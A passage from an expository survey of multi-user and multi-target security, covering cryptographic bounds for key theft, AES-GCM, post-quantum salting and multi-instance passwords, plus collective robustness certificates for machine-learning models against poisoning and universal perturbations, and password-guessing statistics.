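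Their argument starts with an attacker with unlimited computing power who takes every key but one and then forges a message from the last user. The algorithm in the proof has to supply the keys this attacker demands. But then anyone could run the algorithm, rewind it to an earlier point and demand the last key instead. With that key they could forge the message without unlimited computing power, so the algorithm would solve the hard problem with no real attacker. If the problem is hard, the algorithm must often fail to supply keys, and those failures cause the loss.

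This result limits what proofs can achieve and doesn't provide an attack. Morgan and colleagues also note that it doesn't apply to MACs that use randomness or keep a counter.

An attacker who steals all the keys but one is an extreme case. In *Count Corruptions, Not Users*, Bellare, Riepel and colleagues (2024) proposed stating the number of stolen keys, c, as a separate limit on the attacker. They proved that, for any digital signature scheme, allowing c thefts multiplies the multi-user advantage by at most e·(c + 1), where e is about 2.718. With a billion users and 1,024 stolen keys, this factor is about 2,800 instead of a billion.

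The algorithm in their simplest proof generates the keys for most users itself, so it can give those keys to the attacker. It connects the remaining users' keys to the game it is trying to win. It succeeds if all c stolen keys belong to users in the first group and the attacker forges the signature of a user in the second. If it puts each user in the first group with probability c/(c + 1), both conditions hold with probability at least 1/(e·(c + 1)).

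The comparison with a billion is fair only if the scheme already has a tight multi-user proof without thefts. Schnorr signatures have one, because discrete logarithms are self-reducible. Bellare, Riepel and colleagues calculated that with 1,024 thefts among a billion users, a designer could get the same proved security from a group of size 2²³⁶ instead of 2²⁵⁶, which would cut the time to sign or verify by 22%. Their general theorem doesn't cover games in which all users share one hidden bit, such as the encryption game above, so they gave separate proofs for some important encryption schemes.

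They expect c to be small in practice because companies increasingly keep valuable keys in special hardware and tighten their security after a theft. This seems reasonable when keys are stolen one at a time, but a flaw in widely used software could expose many keys at once, and c would then be much closer to U.

### AES-GCM in TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, shows how designers handle multi-user attacks in practice. GCM needs a nonce, a number that never repeats under the same key, and a message counter is a simple way to get one. But if every user's counter starts at zero, an attacker can search for all their keys at once, and T guesses succeed with probability U·T/2ᵏ for U users with k-bit keys.

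In TLS 1.2, each session adds a random 32-bit value to its nonces, so only about one user in four billion shares any given nonce. In TLS 1.3, the two ends of a connection derive a secret random 96-bit number along with the key and combine it with the counter to produce each nonce. An attacker no longer knows the nonce of a user's first message, and that nonce is rarely the same as another user's.

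TLS 1.3's designers adopted this method before anyone had fully proved that it works. Hoang, Tessaro and Thiruvengadam (2018), in *The Multi-user Security of GCM, Revisited*, supplied the proof. An earlier analysis had covered only attackers who try to read messages, not those who try to forge them, and its bound became useless beyond 2⁶⁴ users. For 128-bit keys, the main terms of the new bound are

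128·(T + σ)/2¹²⁸ + σ·B/2¹²⁸,

where T is the number of guesses the attacker tests on their own computers, σ is the total number of blocks that all users process, and B is the most that any one key encrypts. The formula omits small constants and terms that are negligible at realistic sizes.

The number of users doesn't appear in the bound, so extra users matter only because they add to the total amount of data. Suppose a billion users each send 65,536 messages of up to 2 kilobytes, so that σ is 2⁵³ and B is 2²³, and the attacker makes 2⁷⁰ guesses. The first term is then about 2⁻⁵¹ and the second about 2⁻⁵². If all the users had the same starting nonce, key search alone would succeed with probability 2⁻²⁸, which is about eight million times the first term.

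The second term shows why replacing keys regularly still helps. The TLS 1.3 draft that Luykx and colleagues examined allowed about 24 million full-size messages per key. The protocol's designers had required a way to change keys during a connection because they feared that the danger would multiply with the number of keys. Luykx and colleagues suggested that this requirement might be unnecessary, since the GCM part of the bound doesn't multiply. The later bound gives a different reason to keep it, which is that halving B halves the second term for the same total traffic.

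Hoang and colleagues also explain why including forgery was important. A single connection can shut down after one failed forgery, but an attacker can spread attempts over many users without any one of them noticing anything unusual.

AES-GCM-SIV is a variant that remains reasonably secure if a nonce repeats by accident. It derives a new key from the user's main key for every nonce. With 128-bit keys, its multi-user bound is of the order

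σ·B/2¹²⁸ + d·(T + σ)/2¹²⁸,

where B is now the most data encrypted by one user under one nonce, and d is the largest number of users who encrypt with the same nonce. If users choose nonces at random, d stays small and the number of users drops out. If everyone starts with the same nonce, d equals U and the key-search term returns. With 2⁷⁰ guesses and a billion users, the second term is about 2⁻⁵⁸ when d is 1 and 2⁻²⁸ when d is a billion. For cases where nobody can limit d, the remedy is a 256-bit key.

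### Turning a bound into a number of messages

Engineers need to know how many messages they can send before changing keys. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, Thomson and Wood, 2026) converts published bounds into such limits for authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), the type of encryption that AES-GCM provides. It is a draft from the cryptography group of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a research body that works alongside the internet's main standards organisation. The thirteenth numbered draft is dated September 3, 2026. In late November it was still waiting for action by the IRTF's chair, so it hasn't yet been published as an RFC, the series in which internet standards and related guidance appear.

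An engineer first chooses the highest advantage ε that they will accept. For AES-GCM with randomised nonces, the rule is then

messages sent + forgery attempts ≤ ε·2¹²⁷/(L·B),

where L is the length of the longest message in blocks and B is again the most that any one key encrypts. Both counts on the left cover all keys together. In the document's example, ε is 2⁻⁵⁰ and messages are at most 2⁷ blocks long. If no key encrypts more than a million messages, B is 2²⁷. Dividing the allowance equally between messages and forgeries leaves 2⁴² messages, about 4.4 trillion.

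The same rule gives the number of keys that can each use their full allowance.

| Most messages per key | Total messages allowed | Keys that can use their full allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ (1 million) | 2⁴² | 2²² (4 million) |
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 2⁴⁶ | 2³⁰ (1 billion) |
| 2¹² (4,096) | 2⁵⁰ | 2³⁸ (275 billion) |

Changing keys 16 times as often allows 256 times as many keys, assuming the attacker makes at most 2⁷⁰ guesses.

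AES-CCM-8 saves space with a tag of only 64 bits, and its limit in the same example is 8,192 forgery attempts across all users, which is very few for a system with millions of users. For algorithms without their own multi-key bound, Günther and colleagues use the hybrid argument and multiply the single-key advantage by the number of keys. They also say that an engineer might accept a higher advantage with many keys than with one, because the attacker can't choose whose key breaks.

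### A post-quantum design that changed

Multi-target attacks have also changed encryption designed to resist quantum computers. FrodoKEM and HQC are key encapsulation mechanisms, which use a recipient's public key to deliver a fresh secret key. The sender picks a random message, encrypts it and computes the secret key from it. The encryption took its randomness from a hash of the message, which anyone who has the message can compute, so the same message to the same recipient always produced the same ciphertext.

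The smallest versions, FrodoKEM-640 and HQC-128, used 128-bit messages. An attacker could collect 2⁶⁴ ciphertexts sent to one recipient, encrypt 2⁶⁴ random messages and look for a match. They would have a substantial chance of finding one, and a match reveals the secret key for that ciphertext. NIST pointed out the problem privately to FrodoKEM's designers, and Bernstein raised it publicly. The targets are ciphertexts, so the attack works even when the system has only one user.

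FrodoKEM's designers responded by adding a public random salt to each encryption and including it in the hash. The attacker then has to repeat the search for each salt, as with salted passwords. The designers proved that the salt does not weaken ordinary security, but they did not prove that it stops the attack. *On The Multi-target Security of Post-Quantum Key Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Glabush, Hövelmanns and Stebila, 2026) proved that it does. With 2⁶⁴ ciphertexts and 2⁶⁴ guesses, the paper's bound on the attacker's chance of success falls from nearly 1 to about 2⁻⁶². The salt adds less than 1% to FrodoKEM's running time and message size, while doubling the length of the random message would add far more. Kyber, another post-quantum design, already used 256-bit messages.

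*FrodoKEM Security Considerations* (Longa et al., 2026) describes the salted version as the standard one, for keys used repeatedly. An unsalted version, eFrodoKEM, remains for applications that send only a few ciphertexts to each key. *Algorithm Identifiers for FrodoKEM* (Smyslov, 2026) lists separate identifiers for the two, so software can tell which version a certificate's key belongs to.

### What a complete bound names

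A reader can apply a multi-user bound to a real system only if the bound specifies the following quantities. The values come from the TLS 1.3 example.

- The number of users or keys: one billion. Even when this number drops out of the formula, a reader needs to know that the proof allowed for many users.
- The queries per user: 65,536 messages of at most 2⁷ blocks under each key. A limit on total traffic alone would allow one key to carry all of it.
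- The attacker's total work: 2⁷⁰ guesses on the attacker's own computers and 2⁵³ blocks of observed traffic. The two need separate limits because computing power is much easier to buy than other people's messages.
- The number of corruptions: none. The game that Hoang and colleagues used doesn't let the attacker obtain any user's key.
- The success probability, and what counts as success: about 2⁻⁵⁰ for breaking the encryption of at least one user, assuming that AES behaves like an ideal cipher.

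## Breaking many targets at once: keys and certified predictions

A multi-user bound counts the attacker as successful once they break any one key. This suits an attacker who needs only one way into a system. The bound doesn't measure how much more work it would take to break a million keys, which matters if the attacker is an intelligence agency that wants to read everyone's messages. Cryptographers describe the goal of such attackers as breaking m out of n targets, where m can range from 1, as in the multi-user bound, to all n.

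### When every key has to fall

In *Multi-Instance Security and its Application to Password-Based Cryptography*, Bellare, Tessaro and Ristenpart (2011) began the formal study of attackers who must break every target, which they called multi-instance security. Their main example was passwords, which are often so easy to guess that no designer can promise to protect each one. A designer can still try to make a thousand passwords a thousand times as hard to break as one.

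Suppose each of m users picks a password at random from a list of N, and testing one guess takes c computations of a hash function. Trying the whole list against one user takes cN hashes. Without salts, the same search finds everybody's password, but if each user has a different salt, finding them all takes mcN hashes. Bellare, Tessaro and Ristenpart proved that an attacker who computes q hashes can break the encryption of all m users with an advantage of at most about

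(q/mcN)ᵐ,

plus a term for attacks on the encryption method itself. A simple strategy explains the formula. If the attacker divides the hashes evenly, each user's password is among the guesses with probability q/mcN, and this has to happen for all m users.

Suppose a hundred users each choose a password at random from a list of a million, and testing a guess against one user's password takes 1,000 hashes. Finding one password takes up to a billion hashes, and finding all hundred takes up to 100 billion. An attacker who can compute only 50 billion hashes and searches half the list for each user has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding all hundred passwords. The attacker could instead search the whole list for fifty users and be certain of finding their passwords. A tiny bound on the probability of breaking every password therefore doesn't rule out an attack that breaks half of them.

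For encryption, the definition needs more care. The multi-user game has only one hidden bit, so an attacker who learns it from a single user has won. In the multi-instance game, the referee picks a separate bit for each user. The attacker must name the exclusive or (XOR) of all the bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The advantage is

advantage = 2 · Pr(answer is correct) − 1.

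If one bit is unknown, the XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an attacker who has broken 99 of 100 users and guesses the last bit has an advantage of 0. If the attacker had to list all the bits instead, it would be right half the time and have an advantage of almost 0.5. An attacker who guesses each of ten independent bits with 75% accuracy has an advantage of 0.5 against any one user, but only 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, against the XOR of all ten.

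The attacker may also steal keys during the game. They can steal the keys of users outside any group they choose and concentrate on that group, so the definition also covers attacks on part of the population.

### The scaling factor

Auerbach, Giacon and Kiltz, in *Everybody’s a Target*, published in 2020, made m an explicit part of the definition. They took their title from an unnamed US official's remark, which *Wired* reported in 2012, about the National Security Agency's progress in breaking encryption. Their measure is

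scaling factor = work to break m of n keys ÷ work to break one key.

The best possible scaling factor is m, which means that attacking m keys together takes as much work as attacking them separately. If the factor is close to 1, an attacker with enough computing power to break one key can break them all. The factor can even fall below 1 for key search against a cipher. When n users have encrypted the same message, an attacker finds about m of their keys after searching m/n of the key space, so the factor is about m/n.

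Auerbach and colleagues worked out the scaling factor for a hashed version of El Gamal encryption, whose public keys have the form gˣ. The result depends on the group that g comes from and on whether all users share it. The group can consist of the points on an elliptic curve or come from a finite field, here the remainders after division by a large prime. These are their figures for an attacker who must break every one of about a million (2²⁰) keys.

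| Type of group | Everyone shares one group | Each user has their own group |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| Finite field, 512-bit prime | 1.21 | about 2,450 |
| Finite field, 1024-bit prime | 1.00 | about 310 |
| Finite field, 2048-bit prime | 1.00 | about 100 |

Finite fields protect poorly against attacks on many keys at once because the best known algorithm spends most of its time on a computation that depends only on the prime. Once that is done, each key takes little extra work. With a shared 512-bit prime, breaking some four million keys takes about as much computation as breaking one. The Logjam attack of 2015 exploited this to break many internet connections that used the same 512-bit primes, and its discoverers thought that attacking 1024-bit primes might also be feasible. Using separate primes helps, but a variant of the algorithm can reuse some of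 its work across primes.

Giving each user a different generator g in the same group doesn't help, because the attacker can treat each g as one more key to solve. Separate groups do help, but they make keys longer, and Auerbach and colleagues warn that generating a secure group is difficult and that users who do it themselves might make mistakes.

These figures depend on assumptions about attackers. The elliptic-curve results cover generic algorithms, which combine group elements without exploiting how the elements are written. The finite-field results assume that the best known algorithms are the best possible. The scaling factor is only a ratio, so a value of 1.00 for 2048-bit primes doesn't make the first key any easier to break, and it matters only if somebody can break that key.

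The results also cover only one part of a typical encryption system. Hashed El Gamal is a key encapsulation mechanism, so it only delivers a key, which an ordinary cipher then uses to encrypt the message. Brunetta, Heum and Stam pointed out in *Multi-Instance Secure Public-Key Encryption* (2023) that an attacker could break half the users through the key delivery and the other half through the cipher. The complete system may therefore scale worse than the key delivery does. They solve this by stretching the delivered key to the length of the message and adding the two bit by bit, which leaves no separate cipher to attack. They also considered attackers who can steal keys, and could extend the earlier proof to cover theft when each user has their own group, but not in the more realistic case where all users share one.

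### Many discrete logarithms in one group

The figure of 1,024 for elliptic curves is roughly the square root of a million. It comes from an attack on L discrete logarithms, one per key, in the same group of p elements. Each public key X equals gˣ for a secret x.

1. The attacker computes random powers gᵃ and stores each one in a table with its exponent a.
2. To attack a key X, the attacker computes X·gᵇ for one random b after another until the result is already in the table. Then X·gᵇ = gᵃ, so x is a − b.
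3. Since x is now known, every X·gᵇ from step 2 is also a power of g with a known exponent. The attacker adds them all to the table and moves on to the next key.

If the table has T entries, each try in step 2 succeeds with probability T/p, so the next key takes about p/T tries. Those tries increase the table from T to T + p/T entries, which raises T² by about 2p. After L keys, T² is therefore about 2Lp, and the total work is about √(2Lp), which is √L times the work for one key.

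In a group with a trillion elements, breaking one key takes about 1.4 million steps. Breaking ten thousand keys separately would take 14 billion steps, but the attack with a shared table breaks them all in 141 million. The last keys take about 7,000 steps each.

No generic algorithm can do much better. Yun proved this in 2015 for an attacker who must solve every instance, and Auerbach and colleagues extended the result to the problem that hashed El Gamal depends on.

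Because of the square root, elliptic-curve keys behave very differently from cipher keys in a large population. The table below compares a million (2²⁰) keys of each kind, with key lengths chosen so that a single key of either kind is equally hard to break.

| Attacker's goal | 80-bit cipher keys | 160-bit elliptic-curve keys |
|---|---|---|
| Break one chosen key | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁸⁰ |
| Break any one of the million | 2⁶⁰ | 2⁸⁰ |
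| Break all million | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁹⁰ |
| Break all million by separate attacks | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

Random self-reducibility protects the first elliptic-curve key, but an attacker who breaks the whole set still reduces the work by a factor of 1,024. With cipher keys, the work falls by a factor of a million for both the first key and the whole set.

### Separate certificates and a shared attack

Machine learning researchers also prove guarantees for many targets at once. The simplest way is to certify each input in a batch separately, by proving that no allowed change to it can alter the model's prediction, and count the successes. Like robust accuracy, this count allows the attacker to make a different change to each input.

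Some attackers don't have that freedom. A sticker on a camera lens adds the same pattern to every picture. Someone who tampers with a training set must produce only one, and every later prediction depends on it. A single change that causes errors on many inputs is called a universal perturbation.

Let cᵢ(δ) be 1 if the prediction on input i survives the change δ, and 0 if it doesn't. The two ways of counting are then

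separate count = Σᵢ min over δ of cᵢ(δ),

shared count = min over δ of Σᵢ cᵢ(δ).

The shared count is never lower than the separate count, and it can be higher because the change that does most harm to one input may be harmless to another. Suppose δ is a shift in brightness between −1 and 1, and the classifier labels an image correctly as long as its margin, the lead of the right label over the runner-up, is positive. Image A has a margin of 1 + 2δ and image B has a margin of 1 − 2δ. A fails when δ is −½ or lower, and B fails when δ is ½ or higher. Neither image can be certified separately, so the separate count is 0. But no single shift makes both fail, so the shared count is 1.

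An attacker saves effort by reusing the same work against many keys, but here the attacker must use the same change against many targets, which weakens the attack. A guarantee that ignores this restriction is still true, but it underestimates robustness.

### One altered graph

*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2021) introduced the first certificate that models a simultaneous attack on many predictions. It covers models that label every node of a network at once. One test case, Citeseer, is a network of 2,110 scientific papers linked by citations, which the model sorts into six subjects. To classify a paper, the model uses the attributes of that paper and of papers up to two links away. An attacker may delete up to r attributes across the whole network. The certificate gives a minimum number of predictions that will stay the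 same, whichever attributes the attacker deletes.

1. For each node, use an existing certificate to find the smallest number of deletions at which its prediction is no longer guaranteed.
2. Imagine an attacker who distributes r deletions over the network. Count a node as lost if the deletions in its neighbourhood reach that number.
3. Find the distribution that loses the most nodes. The rest are certified.

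Step 3 is slow to compute for large networks, so they allowed the imaginary attacker to make fractional deletions. This speeds up the calculation and can only help the attacker, so the guarantee stays valid.

Suppose a hundred nodes have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, each node withstands up to four deletions, and the attacker can make ten. Separate certificates cover none of the nodes, because ten deletions could break any one of them. The collective certificate covers 98, because the attacker can break at most two. In this example, breaking m nodes takes m times as many deletions as breaking one, which corresponds to the best possible scaling factor. If every prediction depended on the same attributes, five deletions might break all hundred, and the collective certificate would be no better than separate ones.

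On Citeseer, the average number of certified deletions rose from 7.18 to 351.73. This average covers all possible budgets, weighted by the share of nodes still certified at each one. Calculating a certificate took 0.29 seconds. The improvement applies only to attackers who want to change the labels of many nodes. An attacker who wants to change the label of one paper can use the whole budget near that paper, so the old certificate still applies.

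The method also requires limits on what can influence each prediction. An attacker who can add links can bring any node into any other node's neighbourhood, which removes the method's advantage over separate certificates.

### One poisoned training set

In data poisoning, the attacker changes a model's training data. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies bagging, a defence that trains many classifiers on different parts of the training set and takes a majority vote. Its certificate bounds how many test predictions a single poisoned training set within the attacker's budget can change. To be safe, the analysis assumes that an attacker who alters any of a classifier's training data controls its vote completely.

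Suppose five classifiers vote between two labels, and an attacker controls one of them. Image A gets its label from classifiers 1, 2 and 3, image B from 3, 4 and 5, and image C from 1, 2 and 4, with the other two voting against. The attacker can change any one of these labels by controlling a classifier in its majority, so certifying each image separately guarantees none of them. But no classifier is in all three majorities, so at least one label will stay the same whichever classifier the attacker controls.

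Chen and colleagues wrote this choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each variable is 1 if the attacker controls a given classifier and 0 otherwise. Solving the program exactly takes too long for large test sets, so they also divided the test images into smaller groups and let the attacker choose a new attack for each group. This gives a weaker but still valid guarantee. With one image per group, the guarantee is the same as certifying each image separately.

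The experiment used 50 classifiers and 10,000 pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, with an attacker who could control up to 5% of the classifiers. Separate certificates covered 9,576 predictions and the collective certificate covered 9,726, so the largest number that an attacker might change fell from 424 to 274, a drop of 35%. When the attacker could control 25% of the classifiers, the best collective method reduced this number by only 14%. An attacker who can control more classifiers has more combinations of them to choose from, and one combination will probably break most of the vulnerable predictions together.

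These percentages overstate the attacker's strength. Each training picture went to only one classifier, so an attacker can control 5% of 50 classifiers by inserting or deleting two or three pictures in a training set of 60,000. With ordinary bagging, one picture can be in the training data of several classifiers, and the certificate covered no predictions once the budget reached 10%. With separate training data, more than 9,400 predictions were still certified at that budget. Giving each classifier its own data limits how many classifiers one change can affect, much as giving each user their own group makes it harder to break many El Gamal keys at once.

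*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) covers an attacker who changes only a neural network's training labels. Its collective certificate also requires the attacker to choose one set of false labels for all the test nodes.

It is often unclear how close a certificate is to what an attacker could achieve. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) tests this for a group of classifiers that vote, using poisoned data designed for a different model. The group's accuracy hardly fell. The group may be much more robust than the certificate guarantees, or the attack may have been too weak. The researchers couldn't tell which, because nobody has yet developed a poisoning attack specifically for this type of defence.

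### One perturbation for a batch of images

In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) certified the worst accuracy a classifier can have on a batch of images when the attacker adds the same perturbation to all of them. They used existing software to compute a lower bound on each image's margin as a linear function of the perturbation, like 1 + 2δ in the brightness example. An integer program then looks for the single perturbation that leaves the fewest images with a positive bound. The problem stays manageable because the number of integer variables depends on how many images and labels there are, not on the size of the neural network.

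In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each pixel's brightness could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For one small network, separate certificates guaranteed 52.33% accuracy, and the shared method guaranteed 63.33%.

Each image has many valid linear bounds, and Zeng and colleagues chose them separately for each image, before considering the batch. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, identified this as a weakness and chose the bounds for several images together, to prove that no perturbation breaks all of them.

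In the brightness example, the average of 1 + 2δ and 1 − 2δ is 1 for every δ. Two numbers with a positive average can't both be negative, so no shift can break both images. Their program searches for bounds and weights that make a weighted average like this one positive for every allowed perturbation.

They compared all three methods on batches of 10 images from CIFAR-10 and 20 from MNIST. Each figure below is the guaranteed accuracy, averaged over ten batches.

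| Images, training and largest change per pixel | Separate certificates | Zeng and colleagues | Banerjee and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 1 step | 52% | 55% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training, 6 steps | 17% | 17% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training, 8 steps | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 20 steps | 38.5% | 48% | 54% |
| MNIST, robust training, 38 steps | 69% | 69% | 85.5% |

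The gain ranges from a few percentage points to more than twenty. Each batch took at most about 12 seconds, but the method can't handle networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet.

Later in 2024, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh tightened the bounds in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* by dividing the problem into cases and solving each separately. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, from the same year, describes a way to train networks to resist this kind of attack. The resulting networks were more accurate on unaltered images than networks trained to withstand a separate perturbation for every image.

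The guarantees can still be far below the accuracy that testers measure. For one CIFAR-10 network with robust training, Zeng and colleagues certified 30.67% accuracy against changes of up to 16 steps, while accuracy stayed at 98.8% or more under the three attacks they tried. The true worst-case accuracy is between these figures. As with a loose proof in cryptography, a low guarantee may result from a weak model or a weak method of proof.

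### What the two kinds of guarantee cover

A certificate covers every change in its set, no matter how the attacker finds it. Most of the certificates described here therefore hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Unlike most bounds for encryption, they don't rely on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard to solve. The Citeseer certificate is a partial exception because it relies on estimates of how the model behaves when random noise is added, and those estimates have a small chance of being wrong.

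Cryptographic bounds cover a much wider range of behaviour than robustness certificates do, since the attacker in an encryption game can choose any messages. A certificate for changes of up to 6 steps per pixel gives no guarantee against a change of 7 steps or a rotation of the picture.

A guarantee against a shared change holds only if the attacker must use the same change for every target. This is true of a poisoner, because there is only one training set. But someone who uploads pictures one at a time can alter each of them differently, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy of the network in the second row of the table from 39% to 17%.

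A certificate also applies only to the tested batch, but Zeng and colleagues found a way to extend theirs to all images from the same source. Some perturbation lowers the model's accuracy on the whole source the most. If the batch is a random sample, the model's accuracy on it under that perturbation is probably close to its accuracy on the whole source under the same perturbation. The certified accuracy can't be higher than this batch accuracy, because it allows for the worst perturbation for the batch. Subtracting a margin for sampling error from the certified accuracy therefore gives a guarantee for the whole source. With 1,000 MNIST images and changes of up to 6 steps, they could guarantee with 90% confidence that one network's accuracy was above 84.73%.

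By their formula, the margin at this level of confidence is 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 images, 11.5 for 100 and 41 for ten. A certified accuracy of 39% on a single batch of ten therefore guarantees nothing about other images. Ten such batches can be combined, because letting the attacker choose a new perturbation for each batch can only make the guarantee more conservative. If the hundred images are independent, an average certified accuracy of 39% guarantees 27.5% for the whole source.

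Another kind of guarantee doesn't rely on sampling. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked on global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs in a region produce similar outputs. They describe verifying properties that involve several inputs as "much underexplored" compared with verifying single inputs. Global robustness covers inputs that nobody has tested, but it limits only how much the output can change and doesn't count how many predictions an attacker could make wrong.

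The guarantee for a whole source of images is an average, like robust accuracy, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who can choose which images to submit.

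## Targets of unequal strength: passwords and easy inputs

Random keys of the same length are all equally hard to guess, but passwords are not, because people choose them and many people choose the same ones. Inputs to a machine learning model also differ in how hard they are to attack. Some images change label after one step of an attack while others keep theirs after thousands, and attacks on a chatbot work more often for some requests than for others. An attacker who can choose starts with the weakest targets, so the average strength of all the targets is a poor guide to how much work the attack takes.

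### Why the average misleads

Suppose half of a website's users each pick one of ten popular passwords, and the other half each have a random password from a list of a million. An attacker who tries the popular passwords first needs about 250,000 guesses on average to find a user's password, but ten guesses per account are enough to get into half of the accounts. On a second website, everyone has a random password from a list of 500,000. The average is again about 250,000, but ten guesses find a given user's password only 0.002% of the time.

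*The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) gives the example of the gaming website RockYou, where a 2009 breach exposed 32 million passwords. Just over twenty users seem to have had random 128-bit strings as passwords. These few raise the average number of guesses needed per password to at least 2¹⁰⁶, far more than any real attacker could make. Yet by Bonneau's figures, the ten most common passwords opened about 2% of the accounts.

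### Success rate and work factor

Bonneau recommends measures that depend on how much the attacker wants to achieve. List the passwords from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of users who have the i-th password on the list. Then

success rate with β guesses per account = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β,

work factor for a share α = the smallest j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ ≥ α.

On the first website above, the success rate with ten guesses is 50%. The work factor is 10 for half of the accounts and 500,010 for three quarters of them. The success rate suits attacks through a login page that locks after a few failures, while the work factor suits attacks on a stolen file of scrambled passwords, where guessing is limited only by time and computing power.

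Bonneau also converts both measures into bits by finding the length of random key that would resist the same attack equally well. If ten guesses open 1% of accounts, the passwords are as strong against that attack as random keys with 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits. For passwords, this equivalent length rises with the share of accounts the attacker wants to open, while for random keys it stays constant.

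In May 2011, Yahoo! let Bonneau collect data on 69,301,337 users who logged in over 48 hours. The software combined each password with a secret value before hashing it, and that value no longer existed when the analysis began. Bonneau could therefore count how many users shared a password without learning what it was. The table below is derived from the published figures, and its third column assumes that the attacker tries the same list of guesses on every account.

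| Guesses at each account | Share of accounts opened | Guesses per account opened | Equivalent random key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08% | 93 | 6.5 bits |
| 10 | 1.8% | 550 | 9.1 bits |
| 55,000 | 25% | 220,000 | 17.7 bits |
| 2.1 million | 50% | 4.2 million | 22.0 bits |
| 106 million | 75% | 141 million | 27.1 bits |

The last two rows are less certain than the others. About 42% of users had a password that was unique in the sample, so Bonneau had to use a statistical model to estimate how common such passwords really are. As a rule of thumb, Bonneau puts passwords at 10 bits of security against an attacker who makes ten guesses per account, and 20 bits against one who wants to break into half of all accounts.

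The first row shows how much an attacker gains from being free to attack any account. With 1,000 guesses at one particular account, the chance of success is about 7%. An attacker who instead tries the most common password once on each of 1,000 accounts can expect to open eleven. Salting the stored passwords doesn't prevent this, because the attacker isn't reusing work between accounts. Unlike the burglar with a hundred safes, this attacker gains by switching accounts, because the first guess at an account is far more likely to work than the thousandth.

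Bonneau looked for groups of users who chose better passwords and found no group that was safe. Against ten guesses, the groups' passwords ranged from 7.5 to 10.9 bits of security. People who had stored a payment card with Yahoo! did slightly better than average against ten guesses, but no better against an attacker trying to break into half of the accounts. An attacker also doesn't need to know much about the users. With 1,000 guesses against speakers of one language, a list of the most common passwords across all of Yahoo! was at worst 2.2 times less successful than a list made for that language.

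### Choosing whom to guess next

If users choose their passwords in different ways, an attacker also has to decide whose account to try next. In *Multi-user guesswork and brute force security*, Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues studied an attacker who wants the secrets of any U out of V users. The attacker knows the probability that each user chose each string, and each query tests one string against one user.

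With a single user, guessing strings from most to least likely maximizes the attacker's chance of success, however many guesses the attacker makes. If the attacker needs everyone's secret, so that U = V, the same order is best for each user separately, and it doesn't matter whom the attacker tries first.

When an attacker needs to guess the secrets of only some of the users, there may be no strategy that is best for every number of guesses. Christiansen and colleagues prove this with an example in which there are two users and three possible secrets, and the attacker needs only one user's secret.

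| Secret | Chance that user 1 chose it | Chance that user 2 chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 40% |
| C | 15% | 10% |

An attacker with one guess should try A on user 1, which works 60% of the time. If that fails, the best second guess is B on user 1, which raises the total to 85%. But an attacker who spends both guesses on user 2 succeeds 90% of the time, even though the first guess works only 50% of the time. User 1 is therefore the weaker target for an attacker with one guess, and user 2 for an attacker with two.

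A similar reversal can happen when someone encrypts a predictable message with a short random key, and the attacker can guess either one. In an example from the paper, each character of the message is one of eight symbols. The first has a 55% chance of appearing, the next two have 10% each, and the other five have 5% each. The key has one random bit for every character. For a message of ten characters, the most likely message has a 0.25% chance of being right and any one key has a 0.1% chance, so the message is the better first guess. But with 1,024 guesses, the attacker is certain to find the key and would find the message only about 7% of the time.

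Christiansen and colleagues found a simple strategy that is nearly as good as any other when secrets are long. The attacker tries every user's most likely string, then every user's second most likely, and so on. With V users, this takes at most V times as many queries as an unattainable ideal in which one guess against every user counts as a single query. The number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the secrets, so a fixed factor of V matters very little for long ones.

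They also calculated how much extra users help when everyone chooses in the same way. For secrets of k bits, the average number of guesses grows like 2ᵏᴿ. If each bit is independently 1 with probability p, then

R = log₂(pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)/(1 − a), where a = (V − U + 1)/(V − U + 2).

Suppose each of 100 bits has a 25% chance of being 1. Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, an attacker who needs the secret of one particular user makes about 2⁹⁰ guesses. With one user to spare, so that V − U is 1, this falls to 2⁸⁷, and with two to spare it falls to 2⁸⁵. The first spare user helps the attacker most, and the number of guesses can't fall below 2⁸¹ however many users there are. If the bits are perfectly random, R is 1 for any number of users, so the reduction in R comes entirely from the uneven choices.

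These growth rates apply to long secrets and a fixed number of users. Real passwords are short and websites can have millions of users, so the Yahoo! figures better indicate what an attacker can achieve in practice.

### Easy and hard images

Images vary widely in how hard they are to attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, while keeping the total change within a set limit. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), Doldo, Everett and colleagues used PGD to attack an undefended model that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The median image needed only three steps, but they note that some can take thousands.

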